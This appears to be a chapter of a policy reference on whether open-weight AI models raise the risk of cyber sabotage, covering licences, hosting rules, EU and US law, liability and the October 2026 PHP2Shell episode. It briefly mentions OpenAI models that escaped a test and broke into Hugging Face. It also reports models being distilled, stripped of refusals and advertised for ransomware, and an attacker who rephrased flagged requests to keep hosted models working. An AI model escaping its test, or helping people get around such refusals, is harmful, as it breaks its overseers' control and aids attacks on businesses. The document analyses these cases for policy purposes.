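The accusation against Z.ai bears most directly on sabotage. Anthropic says that before GLM-5.3 came out, Z.ai's researchers set out to copy the hacking skills of leading American models. They tried Fable first, gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to another American company's model and the older Claude Opus 4.6 because they thought those had weaker protection. If that is right, strict safeguards protected Fable, but the researchers went on to copy from other models. A provider that guards its newest model closely therefore also has to consider what people can still get from its older ones.

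Copying a model passes on its skills but not the provider's filters, and the new developer decides what the copy will refuse. Anthropic adds that in its own experiments, a copied model could gain dangerous hacking abilities even when the collected answers contained little about hacking. This is consistent with the small effect of Moonshot's data filtering.

Providers can make copying harder in several ways. Anthropic bans networks of linked accounts, uses filters trained to recognise attempts at extraction, and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which would be more useful for training. It reports that in one large test, most attempts to extract the reasoning failed, but some succeeded, and the culprits then used those methods at scale.

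Even if access limits worked completely, a restricted model's abilities would not stay scarce for long. Anthropic has seen no attempt to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, the models it kept from the public, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still caught up with Mythos 5 in AISI's tests within about four months.

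## What do licences, hosting sites and laws require?

Licences, hosting rules and AI laws mostly constrain people and organisations that a court can find, such as developers, hosting sites and honest users. A saboteur already committing a crime has little reason to respect a licence. The rules can still protect businesses if they change which models developers publish or how easily people can get altered ones. As of December 2026, they do this only weakly. The strictest American proposals are not yet law, and the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies against which American and European authorities would struggle to enforce rules.

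### Two kinds of licence

Meta publishes its Llama models with a licence and an acceptable use policy. The policy forbids using a model to create malicious software or to interfere with the working of a computer system. Anyone who publishes a derivative model must pass on these terms. If a user breaks them, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, publish and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Under the licence, the maker accepts no liability. Using GLM-5.3 to wipe a company's servers would be a crime in most countries but would not breach the licence.

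The stricter licence adds little protection against a saboteur. Meta would have to learn of the attack, identify the attacker, show that they used Llama, and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them. Investigators could not identify the model used in the JADEPUFFER or 3AM attacks, even though they had many of the attackers' commands. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that people who run a model privately can also turn off any watermark, a hidden mark in the model's output. Even if Meta won, it would get an order to delete files that the attacker could easily have copied elsewhere.

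No developer is known to have enforced a model licence against someone who attacked a business. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an assistant on an early Llama model. Meta called this use unauthorised, but no lawsuit is known to have followed. Meta has had more success against copying. In 2023 GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed a program that downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights after Meta sent it a copyright notice.

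In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people, alleging that they had used stolen customer keys to get around the safeguards on OpenAI models it hosted. About two months later it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. To pursue the group, Microsoft could examine its own service's records and get a court order to seize a website the group used, but the publisher of a downloaded model has no such records.

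A restrictive licence may still influence people who want to obey the law, and it gives a hosting site a simple reason to remove a derivative model. But it can also keep law-abiding people from legitimate uses. Llama's policy, for example, prohibits using the models to operate critical infrastructure, so a careful water company will not use them for that, even though an intruder would ignore the rule.

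### Hugging Face and altered models

Hosting sites can act without identifying an attacker, because they control the page where people download a model. Hugging Face's content policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans material designed to disrupt, damage or break into computer systems or to generate malicious code. Such material is "subject to immediate action". The company also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning changes, according to ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*. Hugging Face therefore already has the authority to remove a model it considers dangerous.

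Hugging Face has used that authority sparingly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site carried more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count leaves out altered models without such tags and includes any whose safeguards the uploader failed to remove. It also doesn't show how many were good at hacking. Many were probably small models that hobbyists altered for fiction or conversation.

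In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the site still hosted another version of GLM-5.3 from the same person, with its safeguards removed, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders still offered models that they explicitly advertised for attacks. One claimed to have tested its model by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

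The word "designed" in the policy is part of the difficulty, because removing refusals makes a model more willing to help with everything, including medical questions, crime novels and the analysis of a break-in. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool just turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research is the scientific basis for a common way of removing refusals, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available.

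That argument is reasonable for a general model without refusals, but much weaker for a model that its uploader advertises for offensive hacking. Hugging Face could remove every model advertised this way without deciding whether to host general models without refusals. However, uploaders could easily evade such a policy by giving the same weights a more innocent description, so it would mainly make the models harder for beginners to find.

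Hugging Face could instead test automatically whether a model refuses harmful requests, and require identification from anyone who wants one that doesn't. Stokel-Walker notes that in one set of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. But the unmodified Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released refused nothing in AISI's tests, so a site that applied the rule consistently would also have to restrict one of the best open-weight models.

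Moderation would still have some value even if determined criminals could get around it, because a saboteur without technical skill depends on someone else to upload a model with its safeguards removed. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the modified model to everyone.

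If Hugging Face became stricter, some people would probably share models through other sites instead. Alibaba runs a large Chinese hosting site, and people can also send files directly to one another. The Gentlemen ransomware gang shared an altered Qwen model in its own messages, where no hosting site could intervene.

Criminal law already covers some programs made for attacks. The Budapest Convention requires its members to outlaw distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the distributor intends it to be used for that purpose. Authorised testing is exempt. Someone who publishes an altered model and advertises it for ransomware might be covered, but someone who publishes a general-purpose model without refusals probably would not. No prosecution of this kind is publicly known.

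### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model and makes it available in the EU. The Act also applies to companies based outside the EU. De Gregorio points out that publishing a model on Hugging Face can be enough to bring its developer under the Act.

Providers have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. A model released under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation and information duties if its weights and design are public. The exemption makes little difference to sabotage, because this paperwork would not stop an attacker.

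The EU AI Act's duties most relevant to sabotage apply to models with "systemic risk", and open-source models are not exempt from them. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that limit. The provider must then test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

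In 2025 De Gregorio criticised the EU AI Act's open-source exemption as ambiguous. If "open source" required developers to publish their training data, almost no open-weight model would qualify, but a looser meaning might let dangerous models escape scrutiny. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines settled much of this. Developers don't need to publish their training data, but a licence that limits commercial use or the number of users does not qualify. The MIT licence therefore qualifies, while Llama's does not because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta.

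The computing limit is a poor guide to hacking skill. A common rule of thumb estimates training effort as:

**Operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens**

A mixture-of-experts model that uses 40 billion of its weights for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 7.2 × 10²⁴, operations to train. It would fall below the EU's limit however good it was at building exploits, unless later training pushed the total above it or the Commission designated the model. De Gregorio recommends adjusting such limits according to what a model can do in tests, which would suit current open-weight models better.

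### Who answers for a modified model?

Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The new provider is responsible only for the modification.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the original training. In the *Deep Ignorance* study, the heaviest attacks used about 300 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, or about 0.05% as many. Most people who publish altered models would therefore have no duties under this part of the Act, even if they had removed every safeguard.

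The original developer remains responsible for the model it released. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must consider before publication how people might misuse or alter it. This gives the Commission a legal basis for asking about tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. But De Gregorio notes that duties to monitor the model's use or prevent its modification do not work once the weights are public.

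The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers would work best before a release, or against a company that wants to keep selling in Europe. An order to withdraw GLM-5.3 could block European users from its official page and stop European cloud companies from offering it, but it would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. A Chinese developer without European customers or property might also ignore a fine.

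### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns. This summary comes from *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, a statement from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law.

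California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. The hypothetical model above would need about 14 times as much computing to be covered. The law counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total, which helps to cover models that gain their skills from long additional training.

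New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a much stricter version in 2025. Project DISCO, a publication of a technology industry group, complained that this version required developers to guard against uses they could not control and banned them from releasing a model if they could not prevent unreasonable risks. That ban would have significantly constrained the release of open weights. The state has since amended the act to resemble California's, and it now emphasises published plans and incident reports.

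Neither law bans open weights. A developer may publish a model that it knows is good at hacking, as long as it follows its own published plan and describes the risks honestly. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but collecting one from a developer with no American business would be difficult.

### Would an industrial shutdown count?

Both laws address "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the state laws' definitions as broadly alike. Anthropic has proposed the same thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion for a federal law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

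The two large attacks described at the start of this reference, neither of them attributed to AI, show how high that limit is. Converting pounds at about $1.33 gives these figures:

| Loss | Amount | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| JLR's direct costs, July to September 2025 | £196 million ($260 million) | No |
| JLR attack, whole British economy | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | Yes, if lost output counts |
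| NotPetya, Merck alone | $670 million | No |
| NotPetya, eight listed companies | $1.8 billion | Yes, if all their losses count |

Whether the JLR attack would qualify depends on what counts as property damage. It was the most expensive cyberattack in British history, but most of the £1.9 billion was lost production, recovery work and suppliers' lost business. The attackers are not known to have destroyed a factory or its machines. California's definition of property includes intangible property, so deleted data might count, but a court could well decide that cars the company never built were not lost property. The attack might then fall below the limit.

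SB 53 also limits its coverage of cyberattacks to conduct by a model with no meaningful human oversight. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates reviewed every step their models took, so their attacks would probably not qualify, however much damage they did. An agent working alone, as in part of the JADEPUFFER attack, would come closer to qualifying.

A series of smaller attacks wouldn't count either. If criminals used a model to halt 100 factories, at a cost of $20 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. An ordinary business is more likely to face one of these smaller attacks than one that reaches the limit.

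Lawmakers had reason to set the limit high, since a low one would require developers to plan for nearly every crime that someone might commit with a general tool. The limits mainly determine what developers must assess and report, so a developer may still choose to guard against smaller losses. But a developer's statement that a model poses no catastrophic risk does not mean that the model cannot shut down a factory.

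### What Washington has done so far

The US government has mostly used voluntary agreements, but it has also issued one binding order to a developer. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call (2026). Martin reports that in the same month the government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos.

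Anthropic could comply because Mythos is a hosted model. A similar order could not work for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because people in any country can already download it from a Chinese company. The government could try to keep an American developer from publishing its weights, but the only earlier US export rule for model weights, issued in January 2025 and withdrawn that May, exempted open-weight models.

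In July the administration considered limiting open-weight models. Masnick (2026), a strong critic of restrictions, describes on the technology blog Techdirt an industry letter that Nvidia organised to oppose the idea. OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days after it was published, but Anthropic did not. No ban had followed by December.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The participants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

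Several of these companies have published open weights, so an auditor could ask whether they test altered versions of a model before release. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face also puts the owner of the best-known hosting site in the group. But an audit of a company's own models would not have to cover what other people upload to its site, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot is on the list.

### Three bills in Congress

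By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests | Main condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
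| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | Government safety standards |

For open weights, the government's ability to act before publication matters most. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could ask how the model behaves with its refusals removed. SAFE AI would have government evaluators test models even before a company used them internally. Under either bill, the regulator could stop a covered American developer from publishing a dangerous model if the tests included tampering with the model.

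The FRONTIER Act would leave developers more freedom. According to a summary of the July version from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), large developers would have to write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including how they decide to deploy a model and protect its weights. The regulator would also set criteria for when a modified model counts as substantially changed. Those criteria could cover a company that gives an old model powerful new capabilities through further training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The Act would be much less useful against a hobbyist who removes refusals, because the plan requirement applies to large developers.

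The July version of the bill let the regulator raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. Raising them would keep smaller companies out of the system, but would not bring in a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply. The bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines development spending to include money spent abroad and on modification and fine-tuning. Trahan has since revised the bill.

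The American government could fine a Chinese developer's American business, stop American companies from selling access to the developer's models, or try to keep Hugging Face from carrying them, but none of these measures would give it control of a server in Beijing. They would most affect businesses that want to use the models legally, because a saboteur would need only one copy from another source.

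Most of SAFE AI's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind the best hosted ones in hacking skill, they could match today's best hosted models well before the main rules begin. SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, including one Republican.

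States could keep stricter rules under all three proposals, so a state could still set a lower limit for property damage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling". By contrast, a June draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call.

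A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is poorly suited to open-weight models. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A developer cannot do that to a copy on someone else's computer. The requirement would therefore either amount to a ban on releasing the weights of the most advanced models or, if it exempted published weights, leave out the models that are hardest to stop.

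### Who would pay the victim?

A business that suffers sabotage can sue the attacker, but it rarely knows who the attacker is. It could instead sue the model's developer, who is easier to find and may have money. The disclaimer in the model's licence would not necessarily protect the developer, because the victim never agreed to the licence. But the victim would still have to show that the model contributed to the damage and that the developer should be liable for someone else's deliberate crime. Courts in the US and Britain are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence, so suppliers that lost orders but no property would find it harder to win compensation.

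According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits the case of the OpenAI models that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. It less clearly fits sabotage, where the model does what its user intends. Sabotage might count if "unintended" refers to the developer's intentions, but if it refers to the user's, this part of the bill would not help the companies that saboteurs attack.

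Other proposals come closer to covering misuse. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models.

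The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has written two template bills for state legislatures whose effects depend heavily on how they treat altered models. One (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would make a developer who releases weights strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, including harm from derivative models. Strict liability means that the victim need not prove the developer was careless or the model defective. Distributors and infrastructure providers would be exempt, which would probably protect a site such as Hugging Face.

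The other bill, also from the Future of Life Institute, treats frontier developers as manufacturers under product liability law, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. That exception could decide nearly every case about open weights. Removing a model's refusals greatly changes what it will do, even though it keeps most of what it has learned. If a court considered this change substantial, a developer could escape liability by blaming whoever altered the model, even if the developer had known that someone would do so. The exception would not help the developer of a model that never refused.

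Strict liability for derivative models would give developers a strong reason to hold back dangerous weights, or at least to test what others could turn them into. De Gregorio objects that broad liability favours closed models, because open-weight developers cannot see or control how people use their work. This objection is strongest for a small laboratory that could not pay one large claim, and weaker for a developer that ignored its own test results. De Gregorio suggests protecting developers from liability if they follow good practice in testing and release, which would reward careful developers without exempting everyone.

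Foreign developers would again be hard to reach, because even if an American court ordered a Chinese company to pay, the victim would need to find the company's property or income in a country willing to enforce the judgment. In Europe, the updated product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate private individuals and exclude property used only for business. A manufacturer that lost weeks of production would have to rely on ordinary negligence law or its own insurance, so manufacturers should check whether their policies cover lost output as well as the cost of recovery.

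## Do the benefits of open release outweigh the risk of sabotage?

For most open-weight models, the benefits of publishing probably outweigh the risk of sabotage, because most are too weak at hacking to add much to the tools criminals already have. The dispute is about the few strongest models. Nobody is known to have traced major damage at a business to one of them, but investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and GLM-5.3, one of the strongest, had been downloadable for only about three months by the start of December. Delaying the release of models this capable is worthwhile if defenders can use them in the meantime, though a delay does much less for companies that cannot install updates.

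### The case for holding weights back

Anthropic's argument is mainly about giving defenders time. It expected other developers to match Claude Mythos Preview eventually, so it gave the model to selected defenders first. Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3 ended this head start, and that its weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to criminals. They accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too.

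OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar warning on 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes his view that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article suggests the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 completed no exploits in July's government test, but GLM-5.3's results soon made that argument out of date. Both American companies sell hosted models that compete with free ones, which is a reason to check their warnings against events.

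The security researcher Joshua Saxe has a different worry, which would apply even if open-weight models never caught up. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he points out that criminals who use a hosted model leave the provider a record of their methods, goals and targets. He thinks fear of exposure had helped keep attackers from making full use of AI agents. GLM-5.2 removed that fear because criminals could run it privately on eight high-end chips. Saxe expected a black market in which some criminals would run such models and sell access to others. No provider would have logs from which to warn victims.

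Events support only part of Saxe's account. The Gentlemen gang was already sharing an altered Qwen model before GLM-5.2 came out, but its affiliates still used commercial hosted models to carry out intrusions, even though the providers keep logs. Either monitoring deters criminals less than Saxe thought, or the more cautious ones have moved to private models, where researchers rarely find them.

Saxe wants the best models, including hosted ones, to reach company security teams and the firms that build their tools, even if some attackers also get access. He considered it perverse to restrict Mythos, which its provider monitors around the clock, when anyone could download an unmonitored model.

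### The case for publishing

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is one of the best-known defenders of open models. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he argued against the alarm about an open-weight equivalent in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He admitted that this case was harder than earlier ones, because past warnings had concerned more hypothetical dangers, such as help with biological weapons, whereas the weaknesses of computer networks are plain to see.

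Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defence. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes the same argument in more detail. Attackers will use whatever tools they can get, and open models give defenders the same class of tool, which only a few rich organisations would otherwise have. Hugging Face makes money from open models, but it also has direct experience of the problem, because it needed GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems.

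Open-weight models can also help find software flaws before an attack. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) points to the researchers Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl, who have worked on finding them with models weaker than the best hosted ones.

Another objection to restriction is that it leaves a few companies in control of an important technology. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current approach excessive and argues that it will probably make security worse in the long run. In July, Nvidia organised the industry letter against limits on open-weight models. It also has a commercial interest in open release, because people who run their own models need chips, which Nvidia sells.

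The worry about concentration is well founded, since Anthropic and OpenAI already decide which businesses may use their least restricted models. But it is a much better argument against keeping weights private forever than against withholding them for a few months. The gradual spread that Moonshot argues for also involves some delay.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a more general reason to wait for evidence before restricting anything. It argues that governments should act in advance against a danger that would stay hidden until it was too late, such as an AI system planning to seize power. Criminal hacking might cost billions of dollars, but governments would see the damage as it happened and could respond.

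Waiting for evidence is a reasonable way to choose rules for future models, but attackers would keep any model that developers had already published. Waiting is therefore safest when each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. The jump in spring 2026 shows that developers cannot count on the increases being that small.

### Has restriction already failed?

In June, Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, called keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should spend less effort on safeguards and export bans and more on securing public and private computer systems.

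His main example comes from OALABS Research, which obtained the working files of a young man in Addis Ababa who had broken into at least 14 companies. The man carelessly edited his own résumé on a server he was using for attacks. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions, and the models researched targets, wrote exploits and collected data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and continued.

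Keeping model weights private would not have protected those 14 companies, because the attacker used hosted models. Uren believes the attacker could now do the same with a Qwen model on his own machine, though nobody has tested this. The case is weaker evidence against restricting the strongest models, since anyone could buy access to both models he used. Almost none of the misuse in Anthropic's records up to August involved Fable or Mythos.

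In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action, warning that AI is accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of ...". Uren presents the agencies as sharing his view, but the words he quotes only describe the threat. The conclusion that "the genie is out of the bottle", and that nobody can now keep these abilities from criminals, is his interpretation.

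Someone could accept the agencies' warning and still want developers to delay risky releases so that organisations have time to prepare. At least one of the five governments was still pursuing restrictions. In the same month, the US ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos.

Uren told governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. By December, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in British tests, but it is far too large for a desktop computer. Its size still stops some amateurs from running it, though probably not a gang that can rent servers.

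### Black October

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a claim Lambert made in early October, which events soon tested. He wrote that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, and that its weights had been public for over a month with little visible change in the world. He added that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in danger.

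Within weeks, researchers and companies disclosed so many serious flaws and attacks that people began calling the month Black October. *AI Is Changing Everything About Hacking. No One Knows What Happens Next* (Koebler, 2026) lists many of them, including problems in the programming platforms GitLab and Node.js, the cloud provider Railway and a company that issues website security certificates. The most alarming was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, an intruder could use them to run commands on a web server without logging in.

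The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how the flaws were discovered. One of PHP's developers had seen signs of the first flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a server. The cloud-security company Wiz later reported more ways to exploit it. The fixes came out on 21 October.

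All of this was defensive work with hosted models. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) names the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. The discovery of PHP2Shell therefore shows that hosted models can greatly help defenders of open-source software even when the models' weights are unpublished. It is not evidence that GLM-5.3 caused harm.

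Attackers moved quickly too. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Koebler quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company, as saying that it saw thousands of attempts across its network in the ten hours before the announcement and then millions.

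Those figures count attempts, and one person with a program can make a huge number of them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, reports that the criminals had limited success. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, describes a campaign in which China-linked hackers attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network linked to the US government. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix them. The expected mass break-ins still did not come, as the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also indicates.

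The most visible disruption came from precautionary shutdowns. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. *Die KI-Hackingwelle, verständlich erklärt* (Reinboth) lists the port of Rotterdam, Japan's largest bank and the websites of 32 British public services among the organisations that feared a takeover of their servers. These organisations were reacting to a flaw that somebody might use, whereas JLR had shut down its systems only after intruders got in.

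As far as is known, nobody has traced damage from PHP2Shell to an open-weight model. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) also describes a hacker who used ARTEX, an AI agent for testing security, between late September and early October. Investigators cannot tell from the name of such a tool which model was running it, so this case alone does not show whether open weights were to blame.

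### What Lambert changed his mind about

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier passage but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for what was coming, and now described it as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

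He still saw a large difference between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure going down. He used Epoch AI's Firefox attack to illustrate that many steps, such as getting the victim to open a malicious page, lie between a working exploit and real harm.

Lambert's claim about GLM-5.3 has held up so far, but the evidence for it is weak because investigators cannot trace many attacks to a particular model. Criminals may also need time to learn how to use AI. In June, a security consultant told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs in circulation were not very good, and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. A shutdown as large as JLR's would be hard to hide, however, so the lack of any such case linked to GLM-5.3 does support Lambert's claim. The lack of smaller cases provides little support.

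His claim about April seems weaker. The PHP flaws already existed then, and no fix was available. After the August reports, the PHP Foundation made the main flaw its top priority, and people eventually worked through weekends and around the clock, but the fix still took ten weeks. If criminals had found the flaw in April, most of the web could have been exposed for months.

It is uncertain whether the researchers would have found the flaw with Mythos Preview. The PHP Foundation had used Mythos to scan PHP earlier in 2026, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with showing how serious the flaw was. The later model may have been better at this, or the researchers may have known where to look.

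The two sides also never agreed on what would prove either of them wrong. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic, which said the consequences of such abilities spreading could be severe. Neither specified how much harm they expected or by when. Lambert's "fine" was just as unspecific until he explained it.

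*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a terrorist attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

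Those predictions could eventually show which choices matter most, including choices about releasing weights. But they concern terrorism, so a gang that halts a factory for ransom might not count. Predictions about how an attack will happen are also hard to check until one occurs. A better test for business sabotage would specify a loss and a deadline. For example, both sides could state how likely they think it is that, by the end of 2027, investigators will trace a stoppage costing at least $100 million to a downloaded model.

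### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit but has not sped up defence. He thinks this imbalance may be temporary, because AI could eventually install urgent updates automatically without interrupting a website.

For now, publishing a fix also helps attackers. An AI agent can compare the corrected program with the old one and find the flaw, so Silcock advises assuming that an exploit will exist right after a fix is announced. Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, reports a September case in which attackers exploited a flaw a day after its disclosure. Even a hint may be enough for a skilled team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, quotes Dan Lorenc of the software company Chainguard, who learned on a Friday that something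 was coming in PHP and whose team independently found the same flaw that night.

Even companies that update quickly can remain vulnerable. The Linux project Alpine rebuilt its GitLab server after an attempted attack and discovered that updating GitLab had not been enough. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the flaw was in the server's copy of Ruby, a programming language that GitLab depends on. PHP's first repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project corrected it on 19 November, along with other critical flaws.

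Much of this work falls on very few people. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and handled more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Whittaker says the number of reports is rising while the number of contributors has stayed about the same.

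If more people have capable models, they will find more software flaws, but this protects businesses only if somebody has time to fix them. That weakens one argument for open release. Funding the people who maintain widely used software would probably do more good now than releasing another free model that can search it for flaws.

### Small firms and old machines

Small firms cope best when someone else installs their updates. Before the public release, the PHP project worked with the largest web hosts so they could install the fixes early. A shop with a website on one of those hosts could be protected without its owner hearing about PHP2Shell, but a firm that ran its own server had to notice the news and act at once.

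Many such firms could not simply install the update. Arghire found that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The October fixes covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, so firms with older versions had to upgrade first or get a fix from another supplier. An upgrade can break a website's other programs. Sometimes nobody knows the old software is there. Koebler describes programs installed years ago by an employee who has since left and been replaced several times.

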